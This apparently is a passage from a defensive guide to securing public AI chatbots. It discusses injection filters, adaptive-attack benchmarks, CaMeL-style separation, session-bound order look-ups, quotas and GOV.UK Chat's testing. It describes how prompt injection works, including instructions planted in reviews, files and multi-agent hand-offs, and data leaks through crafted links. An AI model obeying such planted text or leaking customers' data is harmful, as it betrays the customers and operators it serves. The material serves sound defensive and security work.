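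An output filter also makes the visitor wait. The Protein Data Bank's help desk shows each reply as the model writes it, which it couldn't do if a filter had to check the whole reply first. The help desk does remove unsafe code before displaying the text, which protects against the kind of flaw found in Lenovo's chatbot.

### Measuring the layers in Hsinchu

Shih and Kang (2025), in *Design and Implementation of a Secure RAG-Enhanced AI Chatbot for Smart Tourism*, added these defences one at a time to a chatbot for visitors to Hsinchu, Taiwan. They first added a system prompt that limited it to tourism and told it to keep its instructions secret. They then added a "gatekeeper" that looked for known attack patterns, assessed the visitor's intent, and measured how closely the question matched the chatbot's documents. Finally, they instructed the model to rely only on retrieved passages and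 added a scan of its replies for leaks. These versions used GPT-4o. A separate version used the newer GPT-5 without the gatekeeper.

The team tried 674 prompts from collections of attacks and sorted 301 of them into types of attack.

| Version | Prompts blocked | Share of the 301 sorted prompts (%) | Share of all 674 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| System prompt | 213 | 71 | 32 |
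| System prompt and gatekeeper | 301 | 100 | 45 |
| All defences | 301 | 100 | 45 |
| GPT-5 without the gatekeeper | 249 | 83 | 37 |

The paper's headline block rate of 100% covers only the sorted prompts. The gatekeeper blocked all of them and none of the other 373. This split is so exact that the sorting may have depended on what the gatekeeper could detect. Of the 373 prompts, 360 came from one public collection, and many may have been ordinary questions that the chatbot was right to answer. If they were attacks, the full system failed to block more than half of the test prompts.

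The results still show that a plain system prompt stopped many unsophisticated attacks. They don't show whether the last layer helped, because the gatekeeper had already blocked everything the test could count. The defences added 0.4 seconds to the average response. Accuracy on 223 ordinary questions stayed at about 95%, but the paper doesn't separate wrong answers from wrongful refusals.

Shih and Kang also describe attacks that got through. Some hid an instruction behind harmless tourist information, which made the message look relevant. Others were spread over several turns, and the gatekeeper missed them because it judged each turn alone. None of the 301 sorted prompts was a multi-turn attack, so the 100% figure doesn't measure how well the gatekeeper stops them.

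### Why most blocked visitors can be genuine customers

A filter can be very accurate and still be wrong most of the times it blocks a message. Suppose the shoe shop's chatbot receives 100,000 messages a month, of which 500 are off topic. A topic filter catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. It therefore blocks 475 off-topic messages and 1,990 genuine ones, so only 19% of its blocks are correct.

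The general formula uses the share of messages that are off topic (*r*), the share of those that the filter catches (*c*), and the share of genuine messages that it wrongly blocks (*f*):

share of blocks that are right = *rc* / (*rc* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

If 5% of messages were off topic instead of 0.5%, 71% of the same filter's blocks would be correct. An operator therefore can't tell from a vendor's accuracy figures how a filter will perform on its own site. At 0.5%, the shop would need a filter that wrongly blocks fewer than one in 200 genuine messages for even half of the blocks to be correct.

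Stopping 475 coding requests would save the shop only about $12. Avoiding embarrassing replies is a better reason to use the filter, but the shop still has to keep most of those 1,990 customers.

It can do so by asking a question when the filter flags a message, such as "Is this about an order, a return or choosing shoes?", and refusing only if the filter also flags the answer. The Hsinchu gatekeeper also asks for clarification when a tourism question doesn't closely match its documents, but refuses requests that are clearly not about tourism.

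If the filter's two decisions were independent, it would wrongly flag only 2% of the 1,990 customers a second time. But a customer who words things unusually once may do so again. In a less favourable scenario, 10% of the flagged customers leave without answering, the filter flags 20% of the others again, and half of the off-topic visitors reword their requests well enough to pass.

| Response to a flagged message | Off-topic requests stopped | Genuine customers turned away or lost |
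|---|---|---|
| Refuse at once | 475 | 1,990 |
| Ask first, if the filter's decisions are independent | 451 | 40 |
| Ask first, less favourable case | 238 | 557 |

Even in the less favourable case, asking the question keeps nearly three-quarters of the customers whom an immediate refusal would turn away, but it stops only half as many off-topic requests. That is a good trade-off for a shoe shop, but it would be a poor one if the flagged messages were attempts to get dangerous advice.

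A milder refusal can also help. Instead of ending the conversation, the chatbot can list what it does and link to a contact form. If 60% of the 1,990 customers used the form, staff would receive 1,194 extra messages a month. Answering them would take about 60 hours at three minutes each, so this works better for a filter that makes fewer mistakes.

### When attackers adapt

The filter in this example catches 95% of off-topic requests because most people who send them don't try to get past it. An attacker who sees a refusal can try something else. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who revised their messages after each failure. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The attackers beat most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

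Many of the tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office and travel tasks while an attacker plants text in what the agent reads. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro with several defences. Spotlighting marks which text to trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The last four defences in the table are filters.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed (%) | Fixed attacks that succeeded (%) | Adaptive attacks that succeeded (%) | Median tries before first success |
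|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 30 | 100 | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75 | 28 | 99 | 14 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73 | 21 | 95 | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72 | 26 | 94 | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59 | 28 | 90 | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39 | 15 | 90 | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39 | 0 | 71 | 46 |

PIGuard stopped every fixed attack and made adaptive attackers work harder, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. PromptGuard barely affected ordinary tasks but stopped few attacks of either kind. None of the four stopped most attackers while preserving the agent's usefulness.

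A perfect score against fixed attacks can also be misleading when a model has no added defence. None of the fixed attacks worked on GPT-5 Mini, but 75% of the adaptive ones did.

Unlike a visitor to a shop, who usually sees only a refusal, the automated attackers could see the filter's confidence score and make up to 800 attempts. But more than 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes together beat every scenario without seeing the filter's scores, although they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls.

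### Why developers' figures look so much better

The newest models appear far more resistant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a document on the model's safety tests, reports a per-query resistance rate of 99.79% for indirect injection, up from 96.23%, and a rate of 99.99% for direct attempts to override higher-priority instructions.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. An attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 5 on 0.2% of first attempts and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The 15-attempt rate was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

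These figures are consistent with the findings of Nasr and colleagues, who tested older models, often with defences added from outside. Part of the improvement is probably real. Nasr and colleagues found that training on a fixed set of attacks gave little protection, but noted that image-recognition models became meaningfully more robust when their training kept generating new attacks against them. OpenAI now trains its models in a similar way. But it also used the same automated attacker, GPT-Red, for the tests behind both Astra figures, and attackers with different methods may do better.

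Results also depend on the setting. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 0.5% of first attempts in the Gray Swan benchmark. In a coding environment the rate was 7.03%, or 2.09% with extra safeguards, and in a web browser it was about 31% before safeguards, according to VentureBeat. None of these settings is a customer-service chatbot. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks typed directly into the chat failed more often than those arriving through tools and outside content, which is encouraging for a shop whose chatbot reads only the shop's own documents.

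The number of attempts matters as much as the setting. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded on 17.8% of first attempts, but by the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. A success rate for a single attempt therefore can't be compared with one for a long campaign.

An operator can't reliably convert between the success rate for one attempt and the rate for many. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rate after 100 would be 99%. Attacks probably succeeded quickly in some scenarios and never succeeded in others, and an operator can't tell from the average which kind its own chatbot resembles.

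Flagship models also have the best figures, but some public chatbots run on cheaper ones. The Protein Data Bank's help desk, for example, uses GPT-4.1 mini. In OffTopicEval, the cheaper models went off topic far more than the flagships. An operator needs results for the model it uses, tested with its own prompt and filters.

### Whether prompt injection can be eliminated

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. That is a striking improvement, but a sample of 129 can't establish a rate of zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, a true success rate of up to 2.3% would still be consistent with the result at the usual 95% confidence level, because

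(1 − 0.023)<sup>129</sup> ≈ 0.05

Real attackers also look for cases that the test left out.

David C argued in December 2025 that there may never be a complete fix for prompt injection. He based this on how models work, not on current success rates. Detecting attacks, training models to put instructions above data, and marking which text is data can make an attack less likely, but none of them creates the separation between instructions and data that models lack. He advises operators to distrust products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and to consider whether a language model suits the job if they can't accept the remaining risk.

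That argument is compatible with a much lower success rate. Developers may reduce successful attacks to one in many thousands without being able to guarantee that the next attempt will fail. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, its *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* similarly conceded that prompt injection was "far from a solved problem", although the company's later models have improved.

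Filters can still be worth having, because most visitors aren't determined attackers. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors a useful but limited defence against unsophisticated attacks. Red Hat compares them to web application firewalls, which block known attacks on a website but don't repair the flaws those attacks exploit.

Suppose 450 of the shoe shop's 500 off-topic visitors try once and give up, while 50 keep trying until they succeed. A filter that catches 95% of first attempts stops about 428 of the casual visitors and none of the persistent ones, so the number who get what they want falls from 500 to about 72. That is a large improvement if the worst outcome is a rude poem or some free code. But if the chatbot can change the email address on a customer's account, the 50 persistent visitors are the most dangerous, and they still get through.

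## Limits enforced outside the model

Persistent visitors who get past a filter can do little damage if the chatbot can't change other people's accounts. Designers can plan for these visitors by assuming that someone will eventually talk the model into anything, then making sure that nothing it can do would cause serious harm. Code that the model can't alter has to enforce those limits.

The shoe shop's chatbot is safe only if visitors could safely use its tools directly. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* recommends that the systems behind the chatbot check whether each request is authorised, instead of relying on the model to decide what is allowed.

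David C repeats a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A shop's chatbot can therefore look up a customer's orders while answering her, but not while reading a stranger's review, because the stranger has no access to those orders. Taken strictly, this means the shop has to summarise reviews in a separate model call that has no order look-up.

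### Rebuilding the order look-up

A visitor signed in as customer 7201 tells the chatbot that she is collecting a parcel for her friend Dana. She gives Dana's email address and asks where the parcel is going. Dana knows nothing about this. In the weak version of the look-up, the model supplies a customer's email address, so it could enter Dana's, which it cannot do in the strong version because there is no field for an email address.

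| Step | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| The message arrives | The server passes it to the model | The server also finds customer number 7201 from the signed-in session and doesn't rely on the model for it |
| The model believes the story | It requests the orders for Dana's email address | It requests "my orders", the only option it has |
| The server runs the look-up | It searches for Dana's address, using an account that can read every order | It adds customer number 7201 to the query |
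| The database answers | It returns Dana's orders | It returns only customer 7201's orders |
| The model replies | It gives the visitor Dana's home address | It has only the visitor's own orders to describe |

The visitor fooled the model in both versions, but in the strong version this didn't change what the database returned. Quarkslab's *Agentic AI the confused deputy problem* describes the weak version in a medical assistant that leaks other patients' records. It attributes the leak to tools that trust the model, not to the system prompt.

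A customer with several orders may want to ask about one of them. The model can supply an order number as long as the server adds a second condition:

order number = (from the model) AND customer number = (from the session)

If the order belongs to someone else, no row meets both conditions. The tool should give the same "not found" reply that it gives for a number that doesn't exist, so visitors can't learn which order numbers are real.

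A programmer might forget the second condition when adding another tool, but many databases can apply it automatically. The shop attaches a rule to the orders table, and the server sets the customer number at the start of each request. The database then hides every other customer's rows from any query the chatbot's account makes. The account must not be able to turn the rule off. The server also has to clear the customer number after each request, because servers reuse database connections and the next request may come from someone else. If a request arrives without a customer number, the database should return no rows.

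The server identifies a signed-in customer by the session cookie that her browser sends with each message. It has to check the session again before every tool call, because she may have signed out since the previous call. If another customer signs in on the same browser, the server must start a new conversation, or the history will still contain the first customer's orders.

In *Confused Deputies in Slack*, Beede reports comparable faults in two workplace assistants that he was authorized to attack. The assistants used powerful service accounts instead of the requesting employee's permissions. In discussions with several participants, they leaked other employees' email and video-call data. Access to the code-hosting site GitHub also continued after a user had disconnected it.

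The server can leave the order look-up out of the model's list of tools until a visitor signs in, and show a sign-in link instead. Customers who checked out as guests have no account, so the shop could email a link to the address on the order.

### Histories, tools and links

The forged conversations that worked on many website plugins fail if the server accepts only the newest message from the browser. The server stores the earlier messages itself, ties the conversation to the visitor's session, and labels each new message as "user".

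Software that leaves the history in the browser can have the server sign the whole conversation at once, instead of message by message as Eurostar's server did. With a common method called HMAC, a secret key *k*, conversation number *c* and messages *m*<sub>1</sub> to *m*<sub>*n*</sub>, the signature is

HMAC(*k*, *c*, *m*<sub>1</sub>, …, *m*<sub>*n*</sub>)

A signature lets the server detect any change to the conversation, but an older copy also has a valid signature. After a refusal, a visitor could send back the copy from just before it and try again, as often as they liked, with no refusals in the history. To prevent this, the server has to remember the latest version of each conversation, so it might as well store the messages too.

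Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* recommends that each tool do one specific thing and run with the user's own permissions instead of those of an account for the whole app. The shoe shop's returns tool could accept only an item and a reason from a fixed list. The server would check that the customer bought the item, is still within the return period and hasn't already returned it, then calculate the refund from the price she paid. Checking only the format of an order number is not enough, since another customer's order number has the right format too.

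The shop can use separate database accounts for reading and writing. The look-up's account can read only a few columns of the orders table, excluding staff notes, and can't change anything. A separate program files returns under its own account. An attacker who found a flaw in the look-up could not use it to cancel an order.

For consequential actions, the customer can confirm outside the chat. For example, the model prepares a return, and the server shows the customer a box with the item, the refund and a button. The text in the box comes from the database, so the model can't describe one return and submit another. Pressing the button sends the server a single-use code that is tied to that return and never passes through the model. If the customer typed "yes" in the chat instead, the server would have to rely on the model to report her consent. OWASP's guidance also puts approval in the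 tool that performs the action.

Too many confirmations make this less safe. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) warns that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. The shop should use the confirmation button only for actions that are costly or hard to reverse. Changes to an account's contact details need the longer sequence of links and delays.

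Displaying replies as plain text stops them from running as code. If replies can include links and images, they can also leak data, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe for customer-service chatbots. An attacker tricks a customer into pasting in a prompt that makes the model look up her data and put it in a web address on the attacker's server. The server receives the data when she clicks the link or, if the address is for an image, when her browser automatically requests it.

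The shop can remove images from replies and allow links only to approved sites. Its software must compare the complete site name, because an attacker could register a longer name that contains the shop's. Someone also has to maintain the list, as Salesforce learned from its expired domain. Data can still leave through approved channels. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes how, when a system is allowed to send email, an injected prompt can put sensitive data in a plausible message.

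### Quotas and the most a day can cost

A *token bucket* limits how fast each visitor can send messages. Its tokens are permits, unrelated to the tokens that a model reads, so "credits" is a clearer word. The bucket holds up to *B* credits and gains *r* credits a minute. Each message uses one, and the server declines messages when fewer than one remains. If a visitor had *b* credits after their last message, *t* minutes ago, they now have

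min(*B*, *b* + *r* × *t*)

The server only has to store the number of credits and the time of the last message. If the bucket holds *B* credits and refills at *r* credits a minute, a visitor can send at most *B* + *rT* messages in *T* minutes. With a bucket of 10 credits and half a credit a minute, a visitor can ask ten questions in quick succession and then one every two minutes. That still allows 10 + 0.5 × 1,440 = 730 messages in a day, so the shop adds a daily limit of 40.

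Visitors can also make each message expensive. Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* notes that asking for a very long answer can cost a company a significant amount. The server therefore needs to cap the length of the output and the input, including the conversation history and retrieved passages. It should also cap the number of model calls per message, since one message can trigger several. A question about an order, for example, takes one call to request the look-up and another to write the answer.

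Suppose the shop allows 6,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens per call, and three calls per message. At the earlier prices of $2 and $10 per million tokens, one message costs at most

3 × (6,000 × $2/1,000,000 + 500 × $10/1,000,000) = 3 × ($0.012 + $0.005) = $0.051

Forty messages cost at most $2.04. But someone who appears to be 1,000 different visitors could cost the shop $2,040 a day, so it also needs a daily cap on total spending. The shop's ordinary traffic, 100,000 questions a month at 0.8 cents each, costs about $27 a day. A cap of $60 leaves room for busy days and limits losses on model calls to $60 a day, or $1,800 in a 30-day month.

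The $60 daily limit is an upper bound only if the server reserves the maximum cost before each message and then releases whatever the message didn't use. If the server adds up costs afterwards, 500 messages arriving together just below the limit, each costing up to $0.051, could take the day's bill to $60 + 500 × $0.051 = $85.50. Tools can cost money too, such as those that send text messages. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) applies rate limits to an agent's outgoing calls as well as to incoming requests.

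A spending cap protects the budget but lets an attacker shut the chatbot down. At 5.1 cents each, 1,176 messages would use up the $60, and 30 apparent visitors could send that many. Genuine customers would then get no answers until the next day. The shop can reserve half the budget for signed-in customers, release the rest hour by hour and show a contact form when the money runs out.

Without a sign-in, the server can recognise visitors only by weak signs such as a cookie or an internet address. A visitor can delete the cookie and change addresses through a proxy service, which rents out large numbers of them, many belonging to ordinary homes. Under IPv6, the newer addressing system, a single household often has 2<sup>64</sup> addresses, so the server should count the whole block as one visitor. But an office or mobile network can put hundreds of customers behind one address, and a tight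 limit on that address would block them all.

Requiring a sign-in lets the shop apply the quota to each account. Attackers can open many accounts, but having to confirm an email address or phone number makes each one slower and more expensive to create. A required sign-in also puts off people who only want to ask about sizes before they buy, so the shop could let anonymous visitors ask five questions before they have to sign in.

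A challenge makes the sender complete a task before each message is accepted. In a *proof-of-work* challenge, the browser has to find a number that, when combined with a value from the server and put through a standard hash function, gives a result starting with *k* zero bits. This takes about 2<sup>*k*</sup> attempts on average, while the server can check the answer in one. If each puzzle takes a second, a customer will hardly notice, but a script can still send 10,000 messages with less than three hours of computing. Picture puzzles are harder to automate, but attackers can pay people to solve them, and some disabled customers can't solve them.

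Quotas also reduce the number of times a visitor can try to manipulate the model. With a quota of 40 messages a day, a trick that works once in 100 independent attempts has a 33% chance of working on the first day and an 87% chance of working within five days. The quota gives staff time to notice the attempts, but it doesn't make a dangerous tool safe.

### Separating instructions from untrusted text

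Session-bound look-ups restrict what the model can reach, and other designs restrict what untrusted text can make it do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a consequential action. They apply the patterns to ten hypothetical products but don't measure how well they work.

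The simplest is the *action selector*. The model matches a request to an action on a fixed list, such as "link to my last order" or "open password settings", and ordinary code carries it out. The model never reads the result, so text planted there can't influence it. Requests that aren't on the list fail, even if they are reasonable.

*Context minimisation* is a defence against hostile visitors. In the paper's example, someone asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to manipulate it into giving a large discount. The model turns the question into a database search, the software deletes the visitor's message, and the model writes its answer from the search results alone. Deleting the message removes the instruction to give a discount, but also anything useful in how the customer worded the question.

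For a product recommender that reads customer reviews, the paper suggests a *map-reduce* design. The shoe shop could use a separate model call to read each review and return only fixed entries, such as "runs small: yes". Ordinary code then counts the entries. An instruction planted in a review could change that review's entries, as lying about the boots could, but it could not affect other reviews or make the chatbot recommend a rival. The shop would lose any details that don't fit its categories.

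The remaining patterns make the agent commit to a plan before it reads anything untrusted. In the basic version, the model fixes its list of actions in advance. In Willison's *dual LLM* version, one model plans and a second, with no tools, reads the untrusted text. The last version has the planning model write a program. CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, works in this way:

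1. A privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program.
2. When the program needs to interpret untrusted text, it sends the text to a quarantined model, which can't use tools and only returns a value, such as a date or a summary.
3. An interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its source. The privileged model doesn't see the untrusted values.
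4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the operator's policies. A policy could forbid emailing private data to anyone not entitled to read it.

If a customer asks to be emailed a summary of some reviews, the program fetches the reviews, has the quarantined model summarise them and sends her the result. An instruction planted in a review can distort the summary but can't add a second recipient.

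### What the separation costs

Garby, Gordon and Sands (*The LLMbda Calculus*, 2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks and compared it with Randori, an agent they had built. Randori also tracks where data comes from, but its plan can approve in advance the use of particular untrusted data in a sensitive action. They ran each combination of 16 tasks and nine attacks three times. Some CaMeL runs didn't finish, so the table counts only completed runs.

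| Design | Model | Tasks completed without an attack (%) | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7 | 1 of 240 |
| | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5 | 0 of 231 |
| | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0 | 2 of 432 |
| | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6 | 0 of 432 |

Few attacks succeeded even with CaMeL's policies off. In about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attack needed an action that the plan for the user's task would never contain, so setting the plan in advance was generally enough to stop it. Turning the policies on blocked the remaining attacks but cut the number of completed tasks by almost half. With only 16 tasks, differences of a few points mean little. The table also doesn't include an undefended agent, so it doesn't show how many attacks would have worked without CaMeL.

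Tests with more models produced similar results. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which one agent delegates work to others. The team, which included Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's designers, ran CaMeL in each agent without any policies. On a set of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

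Many of the failures occurred because the CaMeL agent planned before it saw any results. An ordinary agent can add a step when a result is unexpected, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the paths already in its program. The planner can include both paths when a customer asks the shoe shop to exchange her boots for a larger size, or refund them if none is in stock. But if she asks it to sort out whatever has gone wrong with her order, her request doesn't specify which paths the program needs.

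On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of that improvement came from older models. The rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1 and from 24.6% to 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but without CaMeL it was already only 1.5% for Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5. On this evidence, an operator using a current flagship model would give up a good deal of usefulness for a small gain in security. But Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might succeed where these failed, as adaptive attacks did against GPT-5 Mini in tests by Nasr and colleagues. CaMeL is valuable because its protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

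The remaining attacks exploited the way agents pass work to each other. In a demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, and the database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The first two agents treated the text as data. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted instructions and sent the email. Passing the summary through a separate data channel stopped every attack in the benchmark but lowered task success by a further 3.2 points on average.

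CaMeL also has gaps within a single agent. Garby and colleagues found that a program can leak a secret through a step it skips, because the interpreter tags only the values it changes on the path the program takes. They prove mathematically that their own design rules out this kind of flaw. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the approach to agents that operate a computer's screen, and keeps up to 57% of performance with larger commercial models. The paper also describes "branch steering", in which planted content makes the agent take the wrong path among those already in its plan, though it can't add a new one.

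A more basic limitation for a public chatbot is that CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted. It can protect a customer from a planted review, but if the customer is the attacker, the privileged model will write the program she asks for. The session-bound look-up stops that program from reading Dana's orders. A shop whose chatbot reads only the shop's own text would gain little from CaMeL, and a shop whose chatbot summarises reviews could get much of the benefit from the simpler map-reduce design.

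### What these limits leave open

None of these controls makes the model polite or accurate. Even if a session-bound look-up returns the right delivery date, the model can misread it or insult the customer. The shop can show the order details in a box beside the reply, just as it can use approved text for prices, but the model's own sentences can still be wrong.

The limits also cannot stop people from misusing access they rightly have. For example, a customer entitled to return unworn boots can claim that a worn pair is unworn. The returns tool will correctly confirm that she bought the boots and is within the return period.

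The same difficulty appears in the research. In both successful attacks on Randori, the user had told the agent to read a file and make the payment it specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. A rule that blocked that payment would also have blocked genuine payments requested in files. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tests limits by assuming that the model is already compromised and inserting the attacker's tool call directly. It attributes 14 of the cases it analyses (78%) to attacks that used the same type of action as the legitimate task.

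Stack Overflow's *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* (2026) argues that companies never built many of their authorisation checks into software because they relied on employees to notice when something was wrong. A shop assistant might question a customer's fifth refund in a month, but a tool that checks each refund separately would approve all five.

The shop can turn some of that judgement into rules, such as having staff review a third refund within 30 days, but these rules have to cover more than one tool call. *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that CaMeL has no explicit language for rules about a whole run, and proposes one based on temporal logic, which can express requirements such as every return eventually getting a decision. Someone still has to inspect the boots if they come back with worn soles.

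## Matching controls to the chatbot, testing them and responding to incidents

A chatbot that only answers questions about boots can't approve a dishonest return, so its operator needs fewer controls. The table sorts public chatbots by what they can access. The necessary controls in each row also apply to chatbots in the rows below it.

| What the chatbot can reach | Worst plausible outcome | Necessary controls | Optional controls | When not to deploy |
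|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public information only | A visitor loses money or misses a deadline because of a wrong answer | A clear system prompt; approved text for prices and policies; conversation history on the server; replies displayed as plain text; quotas and a daily spending cap; a way to reach staff | Topic check; input and output filters | A wrong answer could seriously harm someone before they can check it |
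| The visitor's own records | Strangers read customers' addresses and orders | Sign-in; look-ups tied to the signed-in customer; a separate cache and memory for each customer; links only to approved sites | Injection detector; order numbers that are hard to guess | The look-up can't check which customer is asking |
| Changes to the visitor's account | Thieves take over accounts | Proof of identity through established contacts only; confirmation outside the chat; delays and notices for new contact details; a switch that turns off tools | Staff review of unusual changes | The operator can't reverse a wrong change, or has no staff to help customers who can't prove who they are |
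| Shared or internal systems | One stranger's message exposes many customers' records | Narrow tools; a barrier between strangers' text and tools with broad access; staff approval for consequential actions; a fixed list of places the chatbot may send data | A plan fixed in advance, as in CaMeL | A stranger's text can trigger a tool with broad access and nobody approves the action |

Optional controls make problems less frequent, but the operator shouldn't depend on them to prevent the worst outcome. For example, an injection detector is useful alongside a look-up that returns only the signed-in customer's orders, but it shouldn't replace it.

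A single tool can move a chatbot to a lower row of the table. If the shoe shop's chatbot mostly answers questions about sizes but can also change a delivery address, it needs the controls in the third row. The shop could instead launch the chatbot with public information only and have it link to the "My orders" page when someone asks about a parcel. Customers would have to sign in and click once more, but the shop wouldn't have to build and test a new route into its order database.

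Public information can still be dangerous when a chatbot gets it wrong. If a pharmacy's chatbot misquotes a dose, a patient could take the wrong amount before anyone notices, and no limit on the chatbot's tools would prevent that. The pharmacy could display the official leaflet instead of letting the model write an answer.

### Where official guidance agrees, and how binding it is

Security bodies largely agree on how to design AI chatbots. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP advises operators to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model may do and where its output can go. Writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C gives similar advice and puts more weight on safeguards that don't use a language model than on keeping malicious text away from the model.

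For its 2026 top-ten list of risks, OWASP (2026) compared experts' judgements with thousands of recorded incidents. Prompt injection would not have made the list on incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to prevent it, so few clean examples reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if few people attacked these systems. Misinformation ranks seventh but is among the most common risks in the incident data. Operators of public-information chatbots therefore have good reason to reduce wrong answers before buying an injection detector.

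NCSC New Zealand's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) is joint guidance from the cyber-security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. It advises organisations to use AI agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions, only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this advice excludes account recovery and most of the bottom row of the table. OWASP's advice is more permissive because it allows agents powerful tools if other software enforces limits on those tools.

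The UK's NCSC published interim advice in August 2026 on isolating AI agents, restricting their access and having people oversee them, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned or unintended actions. Formal guidance will eventually replace the interim advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes an AI Risk Management Framework and a companion profile for generative AI. These mostly cover how an organisation manages risk, including who is responsible, how it tests a system before launch and how it handles incidents. A shop could use them to decide who may approve a new tool, then use OWASP's list to decide how that tool should check a customer's identity.

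All of this guidance is voluntary, although a large customer or an insurer can make it a condition of a contract. The UK's AI security code of practice is also voluntary, according to the government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK version are binding on any operator that handles personal data, which even a public-information chatbot will do if visitors type in their names. Operators must collect no more personal data than they need, build in data protection from the start, and assess high-risk uses before starting them. They must also secure the data to a standard that suits the risk. The law doesn't list the necessary controls, so a regulator could treat well-known voluntary guidance as evidence of what an operator should have done.

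The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) expects companies that offer AI agents to consumers to be able to show that they continue to comply with the rules. Malcolm (2026), in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, warns that the ICO will act against firms that rush to market without considering privacy. The ICO plans to publish guidance on agents in spring 2027. Until then, operators have to apply the general rules themselves.

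### GOV.UK Chat

The UK government's chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, belongs in the top row. It uses guidance on the GOV.UK website to answer questions about tax, benefits, driving and other public services. It can't look up a person's records or make decisions about that person.

The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes separate safety checks before and after the model writes an answer. An official record from October 2025, the Government Digital Service's *DSIT*, adds technical details. A question goes through these steps:

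1. The server searches the question for phone numbers, email addresses, card numbers and similar patterns. If it finds one, it rejects the question and tells the user.
2. A language model decides whether the message is a greeting, a request for advice, a question that GOV.UK can answer, or something else, and picks a suitable type of response. A safety check blocks inappropriate messages.
3. A search tool finds relevant passages. In October 2025 it searched about 100,000 of GOV.UK's more than 700,000 pages, because the team had removed types of document likely to contain personal data.
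4. The model writes an answer from those passages and links to the pages they came from.
5. Another model call checks the draft for unsuitable advice, tone and quality. The user sees the answer only if it passes.

Removing personal data before the search protects privacy more than either safety check does. A user who jailbroke GOV.UK Chat could probably get it to write something offensive, but the model would have few personal details to reveal.

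The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests AI systems, tried to jailbreak the chatbot before its release. So did testers in a separate IT health check. Both found it resilient overall but warned that nobody could guarantee that every attempt would fail.

The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a website. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the GOV.UK app over four weeks. The team counted 508 jailbreak attempts across the two pilots and reports that its safeguards stopped all of them.

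That is a good result, but it holds only if the team recognised every attempt. A jailbreak that got past both safety checks might have looked like an ordinary conversation in the logs. The team did read some conversations by hand, including 419 from the website pilot, and could have found one that way.

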